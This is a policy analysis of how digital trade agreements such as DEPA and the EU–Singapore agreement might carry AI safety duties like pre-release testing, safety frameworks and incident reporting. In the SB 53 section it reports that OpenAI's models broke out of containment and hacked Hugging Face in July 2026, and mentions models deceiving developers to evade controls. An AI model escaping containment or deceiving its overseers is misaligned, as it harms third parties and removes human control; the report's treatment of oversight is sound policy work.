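# Digital trade agreements as a channel for exporting AI safety obligations

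## What digital trade agreements are and how they could carry AI safety duties

A digital trade agreement is a binding treaty, or a chapter of a wider trade treaty, that sets rules for electronic trade, such as software downloads, cloud computing, online shopping, and companies' cross-border data transfers. Governments have included such rules in trade treaties since the early 2000s. Most treaties devoted solely to digital trade, often called digital economy agreements, date from 2020 or later.

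AI safety obligations are legal duties on the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Typical duties are to have a model tested, publish safety information and report serious incidents. A government that imposes these duties at home may well want them to apply abroad too, since models cross borders as easily as any other software and the dangers they create can spread from one country to another. Trade treaties look like a possible channel because they bind the states that sign them and many states already have one. How far they could extend these duties to other countries depends on the kind of promises they contain.

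### Whom a trade agreement binds

Trade agreements are made between governments, and their rules apply to what trade lawyers call measures, which include laws, regulations, administrative decisions and almost anything else a public authority does. The EU and Singapore's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers "measures of a Party affecting trade enabled by electronic means". It includes the acts of private bodies only where a government has delegated powers to them. The *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (DEPA), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, has nearly the same scope.

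A company cannot break a digital trade agreement. Article 13 of the EU–Singapore agreement, for example, obliges each side to have measures that require senders of commercial messages to get the recipient's consent. A shop in Singapore that ignores this requirement breaks Singapore's law but not the treaty. If Singapore repealed the law without replacing it, Singapore would break the treaty and the EU could start arbitration. A customer in the EU could not start arbitration, because Article 42 rules out any reading of the agreement as "conferring rights or imposing obligations on any persons".

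An AI safety duty would have to take the same route. The treaty would oblige the partner state, and the partner's parliament or regulator would then write the duty into domestic law, choose an authority to supervise it and set the penalties. Article 40 of the EU–Singapore agreement makes this second step compulsory by requiring the parties to take whatever measures they need to meet their obligations. But developers would deal only with the domestic law, which can differ considerably between two countries under the same treaty article.

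Domestic procedure also matters earlier, before a treaty takes effect, because a signature alone often doesn't bind the parties. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade notes in *Protocol to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* that this amendment to DEPA could bind the members only after each had completed its own internal legal steps.

### From the Trans-Pacific text to the EU's agreements

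Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) began discussing electronic commerce in 1998 but made little progress. Governments turned instead to preferential agreements, which two or more countries make among themselves, as Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei (2024) recount in *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*. The United States led this shift, signing the agreements that introduced more than half of all new digital trade provisions between 2000 and 2019.

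The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States and eleven other Pacific countries signed in 2016, set the pattern for later agreements. The first Trump administration pulled out, but the other eleven countries went ahead with a successor, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), in force since 30 December 2018. Its electronic commerce chapter repeats the 2016 chapter word for word, according to Burri's *Digital Trade*, so American drafting kept spreading through a treaty the United States never joined. The United States took its approach further in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), concluded in 2018 and in force since 2020, and in a 2019 digital agreement with Japan.

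Burri sorts the contents of a modern chapter into two groups. The first makes online business easier by having the parties recognise electronic signatures and contracts, accept electronic customs forms and protect online consumers. The second deals with data and newer questions. In the CPTPP, governments may not stop companies from sending data abroad, make them keep their servers in the country, or demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. The chapter also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions and discrimination against foreign digital products. Rules in the first group are more common. Burri counts 100 agreements with rules on electronic signatures and 94 with rules on paperless trading, but only 49 that deal with data flows and 32 that ban requirements to store data locally.

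*The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) describes a dataset of 432 preferential trade agreements from January 2000 to November 2023. Of these, 214 have some provision on digital trade and 122 have a whole chapter on it. Such provisions are now close to universal in new agreements, appearing in 44 of the 49 that governments signed or concluded from January 2020 onwards.

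The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) was the first treaty to deal only with digital trade. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed it on 12 June 2020, and it took effect for New Zealand and Singapore on 7 January 2021, according to *DEPA text and resources* from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. South Korea joined in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026. Eight more economies, including China and Canada, have applied to join, according to *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry.

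Jones and colleagues compared twelve agreements from 2018 to 2023 and found that those following Singapore's model cover 14 issues that the American ones do not, including digital identities and AI governance. The Singapore-style agreements also put more weight on cooperation between regulators and on common technical standards, but much of their new material creates no firm obligations.

The EU came late to digital trade rules but has moved quickly since. Its agreement with Singapore, in force since 1 February 2026, is its first stand-alone bilateral one, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). The EU then signed an agreement with South Korea on 10 June 2026, which its diplomatic service, the EEAS, announced in *EU and the Republic of Korea sign landmark Digital Trade Agreement* (2026).

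The Korean agreement still needs the consent of the European Parliament, which can approve or reject it but not amend it. The Parliament's trade committee backed it by 32 votes to 5. The Brussels Times expected the full vote in December (*EU edges towards landmark digital trade pact with South Korea*, 2026). Talks with Canada began in March 2026 and ended on 30 October, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026). Lawyers and translators still have to go through that text before the two sides sign it.

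### How firmly the wording binds

A binding treaty can contain articles that demand very little, and the verb usually shows how much an article demands. A party that "shall" do something must achieve the result. A party that "shall endeavour" to do something must make an effort, and a partner alleging a breach would have to prove a lack of effort. Parties that "recognise" the importance of something have only agreed on a statement. Provisions of the last two kinds are called best-endeavour provisions.

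Article 12 of the EU–Singapore agreement contains all three. Each side shall have laws against misleading and fraudulent online selling, and shall endeavour to make sellers give their identity and contact details. The parties also recognise the importance of giving consumer agencies adequate powers. A government would breach the article by having no law against online fraud, but not by having a weak consumer agency.

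The verb is an imperfect guide, though. Jones and colleagues use a distinction from international relations, in which law is "hard" when it is obligatory and precise and a third party can interpret or enforce it, and "soft" when it is weak on any of these counts. Under Article 6 of the EU–Singapore agreement, each party "shall encourage transparency by enterprises" about how they protect personal data. This is formally an obligation, but a party could meet it with almost any leaflet or speech.

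The wording around a rule can also affect whether it creates a new obligation. Both the CPTPP and DEPA contain the sentence "Each Party shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means". In the CPTPP it is a plain obligation. The original DEPA puts it in quotation marks, after the parties "affirm their level of commitments" on the subject, which reads more like a record of what they had promised elsewhere than a new promise. In 2023 DEPA's members signed the Protocol to reinforce "the legal certainty and enforceability of key rules", according to New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Checking whether a treaty already contains a duty on AI therefore requires reading the text around a rule as well as the rule itself.

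A digital partnership is weaker than any of this because it is a political arrangement for cooperation, not a treaty. It involves meetings and joint projects but no obligations that a tribunal could enforce. The EU has partnerships with Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Canada. The names can be misleading, since DEPA and the Korea–Singapore Digital Partnership Agreement of 2023 both have "partnership" in their titles but are treaties.

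So far, the EU and its partners have tended to address AI through weaker cooperation arrangements rather than in digital trade agreements themselves. Article 14 of the EU–Singapore agreement names the Digital Partnership as the key framework for cooperation on digital matters and lists AI first among its examples. The split is clearer with South Korea. An EEAS factsheet (2026) describes the trade agreement as containing binding rules and says that the two sides, which both recognise the importance of AI safety, will conclude a separate cooperation arrangement on AI.

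### Three meanings of "exporting" a safety duty

People who speak of exporting a safety rule through trade treaties can mean three different things, and each needs a different clause.

In the first form, the partner must adopt a similar duty. For example, Singapore would promise the EU to pass a law requiring developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to a Singaporean authority. This is export in the full sense, because the duty would then exist in Singapore's law too and cover companies that never sell anything in the EU. Article 6 of the EU–Singapore agreement already takes this form for personal data, obliging each side to "adopt or maintain" a legal framework for its protection.

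In the second, the partner promises not to challenge the duty. For example, Canada would require a safety test before a frontier model goes on sale there, and the EU would agree not to challenge the test as a trade barrier. EU law would not change, and the Canadian duty would apply to European developers only if they wanted to sell frontier models in Canada.

Existing agreements give some AI safety measures partial protection from legal challenge. Article 5 of the EU–Singapore agreement forbids certain restrictions on data flows but allows exceptions for legitimate public policy objectives, and a footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as a possible objective. The exception does not cover measures that discriminate arbitrarily, serve as a disguised restriction on trade, or restrict data transfers more than necessary, so the other party can still bring a case on any of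 these grounds.

In the third, each side accepts the other's test results, which trade lawyers call mutual recognition. For example, South Korea would accept a report from an approved laboratory in Singapore that a model had passed its safety evaluation, without making the developer repeat the work in Seoul. Mutual recognition relies on an existing duty to test and does not create one, although a country might find it easier to introduce such a duty if its own companies could use the results abroad.

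The current provisions on mutual recognition require the parties only to try. Under Article 23 of the EU–Singapore agreement, the parties "shall endeavour" to use mechanisms for recognising each other's conformity assessments, the procedures that show whether a product meets a requirement. DEPA's parties shall endeavour to recognise each other's data protection trustmarks, which certify a company's handling of personal data.

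In practice, a government could succeed in one of these senses but not another. It could win complete protection for its own testing law, yet ten years later no partner might have copied it. Or it could persuade a partner to adopt a testing duty while its own developers still had to undergo two sets of tests.

### Why these agreements mostly restrain regulation

The first of the three is the furthest from what trade treaties normally do, which is open markets. Exporters who cannot sell abroad are usually blocked by a foreign government's rule, and hardly ever by the absence of one, so they ask their own government to get rules removed. According to Jones and colleagues, the United States focused its agreements on freeing data flows and removing measures that its large technology companies saw as obstacles to their business.

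Promising restraint is also much easier than promising to regulate. A government can often keep a promise not to tax downloads by doing nothing. To keep a promise to regulate, it has to pass a law and pay for its enforcement, and the two sides must first agree on what the law should contain. On many digital subjects they do not agree. Burri and colleagues call the commitments in recent treaties "shallow" and connect this with differences in how countries regulate at home.

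Governments also protect their freedom to regulate differently from their partners. Article 3 of the EU–Singapore agreement reaffirms each side's right to regulate, and Global Affairs Canada, in *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement*, lists fields in which Canada keeps its ability to make rules under the new deal, such as privacy, cybersecurity and national security. This freedom helps a country that wants to impose an AI safety testing duty, but it also helps a partner that wants to decline one.

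The main exceptions, where the treaties do require governments to regulate companies, are privacy, consumer protection and spam. The parties justify these rules as good for trade. Article 6 of the EU–Singapore agreement, for example, states that strong data protection contributes to trust in the digital economy and to the development of trade. A negotiator who wanted a binding duty on AI safety would probably have to make a similar case, that customers and governments will buy foreign models more readily if they know that someone has tested them.

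## Defining the duty: evaluation, transparency and incident reporting

Before proposing a safety duty to a partner, a negotiator has to know exactly what it requires. The easiest place to start is an existing domestic law. By late 2026 the EU and three American states had enacted rules for the developers of the most capable models. These laws have a lot in common, especially on documenting risks and reporting incidents, but they differ in which models they cover, how quickly developers must report incidents and the penalties for a breach.

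### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 53 applies to nearly all of these models. A developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The developer must also supply information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

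Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks the models pose. They must also protect the models against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commission can also designate models below that threshold case by case because of their capabilities. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that it does not pose systemic risk.

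"Without undue delay" is vague, and Article 55 doesn't explain how to run an evaluation either. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after independent experts had drafted it, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the safety chapter, signatories write a risk management framework, send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

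- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, though the Act binds both companies.

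Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not propose changing the dates for Articles 53 and 55.

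### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", but the heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

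SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased weights. The law doesn't prescribe what the developer must commit to, but the developer must comply with whatever it publishes, so its voluntary commitments become legally binding. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent of any third-party involvement. It could meet that last requirement by stating that no third party took part, since the law does not require outside testing.

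*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind this approach. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, yet waiting leaves the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. That could suit a treaty, because partners that disagree about the right safety test might still agree that developers should publish the tests they use. But the commitment could be very weak if a partner had nobody competent to read the documents. Ziosi et al. think even California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

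Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's maximum.

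The law's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or bodily injury caused by loss of control over a model, or by tampering with or stealing its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

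This narrowness mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state considered the hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. A treaty that adopted SB 53's definition would have the same gap.

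### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in 2027, according to a Fox News opinion article. The thresholds are the same as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and large developers must likewise publish a safety framework. But they have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers.

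Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a fast-moving technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and reports an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

The federal government has not joined this consensus. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot strike down a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53. The federal position matters more for trade agreements than for companies in California, because American states can't conclude trade treaties. California's duties could enter such a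 treaty only if the federal government or another country adopted them.

Washington instead has a voluntary accord, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the companies are also to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways" (AFP, 2026, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*). The accord is fewer than 400 words long and has no compute threshold, reporting deadline or penalty, and Microsoft did not sign it.

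Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral commitment offers little that a negotiator could write into a trade agreement. According to its text, codifying the steps in law may make sense "over time". If Congress did so, external auditing would be the most interesting step to export, since SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors.

### Canada's consultation and the call for mandatory tests

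Canada is at an earlier stage. Its innovation ministry held a public consultation on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September 2026, according to the trade-compliance association ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026). The ministry asked for views on labelling AI-generated content, tracking serious AI incidents and monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A consultation creates no duty and sets no threshold, deadline or penalty, but this one suggests that, of the measures discussed here, incident reporting is where Canada is most likely to have its own rules to offer a partner.

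Canada has also shown interest in going further. On 21 September it joined more than 20 countries, including Germany, in calling for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, AFP reports. France, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and the United States did not sign. The signatories would be natural partners for a testing clause, but most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China.

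### How a compute threshold ages

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous a model is. When the EU drafted the AI Act, training compute was also a fair guide to capability. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of learning from large amounts of data, then made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute Based AI Policies*. More pre-training compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since come to rely more on other methods, such as training one model on the outputs of another, and the rules often fail to count the compute these methods use.

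Compute thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need less computation for the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would be well above California's threshold. In 2026, a developer could train an equally capable and no less dangerous model with about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. By 2028, the figure would be about 7 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

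Something like this has already happened. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, as its chief science officer disclosed in December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). SB 53 counts those stages too, so adding up the operations differently would not bring the models under the law.

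According to a reply to the same post, Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 covers them. But the law's duties apply to particular models, so a company can be a large frontier developer because of one very large model and still have no duty to report an incident involving a smaller one. A treaty with a threshold fixed at 10^26 would likewise miss most of the year's Claude models.

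Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for SB 53's failure to cover the Hugging Face hack, but that is probably only part of the explanation. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage falls outside most of the law's definition of an incident, however much computation went into the model. To cover such hacks, a lower threshold would need to be paired with a broader definition.

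Moving the line to 10^25 buys time but doesn't stop the ageing. Governments have several ways to deal with that:

- **Updating the number.** The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without passing a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes, but changing them is up to the legislature.
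- **Designating models by capability.** The Commission's power to do this catches efficient models, but it requires an authority able to judge them, and a trading partner may suspect that it will pick on foreign companies.
- **Regulating the company.** The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules for the large businesses that build the most powerful models, much as financial regulators supervise banks and insurers. A new training method would then not take a developer's models out of the rules, although a small company with a very capable model might escape.
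- **Measuring something else.** Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. It tracks capability more directly than compute does, but it leaves out everything the model learns in those later stages.

Treaty drafters would do better to leave the definition of a frontier model to domestic law, or to a committee that can revise it, than to put a number in the text, because every party would have to approve a change to that number. However, two parties might then cover different models.

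### Five test measures

"AI safety obligations" is too broad a term to test against trade law, which may allow one duty and forbid another. Five sample measures cover the range, from duties that legislatures have already enacted to ones that developers would strongly resist. Suppose that a country requires the following from every developer, foreign or domestic, that wants to offer a frontier model on its market:

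1. **Pre-release testing.** The developer gives an evaluator that the government has designated query access to the model 30 days before release. The evaluator can send the model prompts and study its answers, but does not receive a copy.
2. **A published safety framework.** The developer publishes its procedures for managing severe risks, together with a summary of its test results.
3. **Incident reporting.** The developer reports serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in danger.
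4. **Access to weights.** The developer provides the model's weights for testing in a secure facility inside the country.
5. **Inspection of source code.** The developer opens the source code that it uses to train and deploy the model to government inspectors.

The second and third measures are close to SB 53, and the third uses the same deadlines. The first goes further than the EU's code, which has developers arrange outside evaluations themselves and sets no fixed 30-day period. None of the laws above routinely requires a developer to deliver its weights or open its code. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, for an evaluation, but only as part of an investigation into that particular model.

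Nearly every legal test will depend partly on how much a developer has to reveal, since many trade rules exist to protect confidential business information. Publishing a framework reveals the least. Readers learn which dangers the developer looks for, what results would make it delay a release and how its latest model performed. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of information it has removed and why. A treaty clause could easily allow the same redactions.

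An incident report describes what went wrong and may show how to cause it again. This can embarrass a company and help an attacker, so it matters who can read the report. California's short form asks for the date, a plain description of the event, why it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The state exempts these reports from its public records law. Developers might be reluctant to report anything useful to a partner country with weaker confidentiality rules.

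Query access to an unreleased model reveals that it exists, what it can do and roughly when it will be released. That would be valuable to a competitor for a month or so, but most of it becomes public on release. Someone with enough of a model's answers can also copy it by training another model on them. Limiting the number of queries and banning reuse of the answers would reduce this risk. Testers looking for dangerous abilities may also want the model without its usual safeguards, a version the developer would never offer to customers.

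Evaluators often want more than a model's answers, and the secrets then become harder to separate from the safety evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep out information that could help its competitors. This was a voluntary study of a company's research, not a test of one product, so it doesn't mean that 30 days of queries would cause the same difficulty. But it suggests that a designated evaluator may learn things that it can pass on to a regulator but never publish.

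Handing over weights is a much bigger step, because anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without paying to develop it and can train it further to remove its safeguards. Testers want the weights partly because they can then check how easily the safeguards can be removed and examine the model's internal workings, neither of which is possible through ordinary queries. A secure facility lowers the chance of theft, but the developer has to trust its guards, its computers and the government behind it, and would have to trust ten such facilities if ten countries imposed the same duty.

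The source code used to train a model can show how a company prepares its data, which algorithms it uses and how it uses computing power more efficiently. If algorithms account for much of the recent progress, as McCandlish argues, this may be a leading developer's most valuable secret. Deployment code can show how the model's filters work, and so how to get past them. But inspectors could read all the code without learning whether the model will help someone build a weapon, because its behaviour depends on the parameters it learned in training. For most safety questions, they would learn more from testing the model.

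## Reading what existing agreements already say about AI

Before drafting anything new, a negotiator should check whether a treaty already requires one of the five test measures. Several trade agreements have an article on AI, and some of these articles mention safety, but that alone doesn't tell a reader how much they require. Four questions help to find out:

1. What is the verb? "Shall" binds a government far more firmly than "shall endeavour" or "recognise".
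2. What is the object of the verb? A government may have to pass a law, promote a voluntary guideline or merely exchange information.
3. Who follows up? A vague promise can still lead somewhere if a committee meets regularly and asks what each government has done about it.
4. Can a partner bring a dispute? Some agreements keep whole articles out of dispute settlement. Where they don't, the complaining government still needs a promise definite enough to break.

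### DEPA's article on AI, phrase by phrase

DEPA has a full article on AI. In the text from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, Article 8.2 runs to four short paragraphs.

In paragraph 1, the parties recognise that the use of AI has become increasingly widespread. This is a statement of fact, so no government could breach it.

In paragraph 2, the parties recognise the importance of developing frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible use of AI technologies". Here "safe" describes the use of AI, not its development. A hospital that double-checks a diagnostic model's answers is using AI safely, whatever the developer did before release. Pre-release testing and the other test measures apply to developers, so they fit this wording badly.

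In the same paragraph, the members also acknowledge the benefits of aligning these frameworks internationally, "in order to facilitate, as far as possible, the adoption and use" of AI across their countries. The stated reason for alignment is commercial, since a company can sell AI more easily where the rules match. A negotiator could cite this in favour of a common testing rule, although the members would also be aligned if none of them had such rules.

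Paragraph 3 contains the main promise. The parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of frameworks for AI ethics and governance, again with the aim of trusted, safe and responsible use. A party only has to try to promote adoption, and the paragraph doesn't say who should adopt the frameworks. It could be a parliament, a regulator or companies. The frameworks don't have to be laws, so a ministry that published voluntary guidelines and ran a few workshops for businesses would probably have met the obligation.

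The drafters wrote a stronger obligation into Article 2.3 of the same treaty. It provides that "Each Party shall maintain a legal framework governing electronic transactions", and that framework must be consistent with one of two named United Nations texts. A country without such a law would be in breach. If Article 8.2 had been written this way, each member would have had to maintain a legal framework on AI that followed a specified international model.

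Under paragraph 4, the parties shall endeavour, when adopting the frameworks, to "take into consideration" internationally recognised principles, "including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values". A government can consider a principle and then decide against it, so the reference to transparency doesn't oblige developers to publish their test results. The list doesn't mention testing, security or incident reporting.

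DEPA doesn't define AI either, so Article 8.2 applies in the same way to a frontier model and a spam filter.

### Follow-up and disputes under DEPA

Suppose New Zealand invoked Article 8.2 of DEPA to try to get Chile to regulate frontier models. Chile could defend itself by citing almost any guideline or strategy that encouraged responsible use. New Zealand would have to show that Chile had not tried to promote a framework, and even a half-hearted attempt would defeat its claim. DEPA has a module on dispute settlement, but the wording of Article 8.2 would give a panel very little to enforce.

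The Joint Committee, which includes every member government, offers New Zealand more. At each meeting, every party "shall report on its plans for, and progress towards" implementing the agreement. This is a firm duty, and New Zealand could use the meetings to ask what Chile had done about AI. The committee can also set up subsidiary bodies and consider amendments. Cooperation under the treaty may extend to "mutual recognition, equivalence or harmonisation", so the members could start work on common tests for frontier models without negotiating a new agreement.

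But they couldn't force anyone to take part. The committee decides by consensus, so any party present can block a decision by objecting. The members must hold a first meeting, but after that they choose how often the committee meets.

DEPA's transparency module requires governments to promptly publish their laws and regulations on matters the agreement covers. Where possible, they must also publish proposals in advance and, where appropriate, let the other members comment. The module does not require developers to publish anything. If South Korea drafted an incident-reporting law, the other members would probably hear about it early, and some might copy the draft while others might object to it.

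### Singapore's agreements with Australia, the UK and South Korea

Singapore has used similar language with other partners. Its 2020 agreement with Australia is a little firmer than DEPA because it says the two countries "shall cooperate" on AI, though this covers only sharing research and industry practices, promoting responsible use and encouraging commercial opportunities. The agreement returns to "shall endeavour" for governance frameworks. The two governments put more practical plans in a separate memorandum on AI, which has no treaty force.

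The AI article in Singapore's agreement with the UK also covers other emerging technologies, and it too requires the parties only to endeavour to do what it sets out. Under a general provision in the UK government's *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), the parties "may" cooperate through memoranda of understanding, joint projects or international forums. A safety institute in London could therefore agree joint evaluations with one in Singapore, but neither government has to allow this.

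Where a phrase appears in a treaty affects whether it binds the parties. The *Digital Partnership Agreement*, from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, lists "effective regulation of the digital economy" among the objectives of the treaty between South Korea and Singapore. An objective can help a tribunal interpret an unclear article elsewhere in the treaty, but it doesn't oblige either country to regulate AI or anything else.

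### The EU's preference for digital partnerships

The EU–Singapore agreement has no article on AI. In the text published in the EU's Official Journal, the term appears only in a footnote on data flows and in Article 14, which leaves cooperation on AI mainly to the Digital Partnership.

Under Article 14, the parties "shall" exchange information on regulation, and the exchange must cover electronic authentication, spam, the protection of consumers and platform workers, and copyright. AI is not listed and could come in only under the last item, which covers any other matter relevant to the development of digital trade. The EU could raise its rules for frontier models under that item. If Singapore accepted that the subject was relevant, it would have to take part in an exchange about them, but neither party would have to make any domestic changes.

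Article 23, on standards and testing, might be more useful for AI safety even though it doesn't mention AI. The parties shall encourage their standards bodies to take part in international work on digital trade. In "emerging areas of mutual interest" they shall endeavour to do the same for services, which matters because customers mostly use frontier models as online services. The commitment to share information about rules for such services is even weaker, since each party shall only endeavour, on request and where appropriate, to encourage its bodies to provide it.

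Article 33 applies dispute settlement to "any dispute" about the agreement's interpretation and application, and nothing excludes Articles 14 and 23. The EU could in theory take Singapore to arbitration over them, but it could hardly win unless Singapore had refused to cooperate at all. An existing committee on services, investment and government procurement handles follow-up, and its members are likely to be trade officials rather than people who evaluate AI models.

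In practice, the EU does most of its work on AI with these partners through the digital partnerships. The one with Singapore dates from February 2023 and the one with Canada from December 2023. The EU and Canada signed a memorandum of understanding on AI when their partnership's council met in Montreal in December 2025. The EU plans a separate AI arrangement with South Korea that follows the same pattern.

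Governments have good reasons to use memoranda. Officials can agree one in months, without a vote in the European Parliament, and can change it when the technology changes. A memorandum can also cover practical details that trade negotiators would avoid, such as which two laboratories will run a test together. It suits governments that already want to cooperate on AI safety, but if one side loses interest after an election, the other has no grounds for a legal complaint.

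### Two agreements whose texts are not yet public

The two newest agreements could change this picture, but neither government announcements nor news reports are a substitute for the articles themselves.

The EU and Canada have finished negotiating their agreement, Canada's first of this kind, but have not yet signed it. Global Affairs Canada's page on the agreement has a summary but no treaty text. The European Commission's summary lists rules on data flows, electronic contracts, signatures and invoices, spam and misleading sales practices, but none on AI. Canada also does not list AI among the fields in which it says it has kept its freedom to regulate, though it gives that list only as examples. The agreement might still have an AI article that neither side thought worth mentioning, or it might leave AI to the Digital Partnership, as the EU did with Singapore.

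The members of ASEAN, the association of eleven Southeast Asian countries, signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026 (Cepeda 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). The agreement is legally binding and sets common rules on subjects that include AI. It enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, and will replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

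DEFA's full text was not public in June, according to the British industry association techUK, and still did not appear to be public in early December. The descriptions available so far are brief. Singapore's trade ministry said in May that DEFA breaks new ground by addressing AI, financial technology and source-code protection (Abu Hassan (2026), *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*). After the signing, *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (Nuval, 2026) described a plan to use emerging technologies such as AI to promote innovation.

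That sounds more like promoting AI than requiring developers to test it. DEPA is also legally binding and covers AI, so those two features don't show that DEFA goes further. Once the DEFA text is published, readers can check whether its AI provisions require action or only encourage it.

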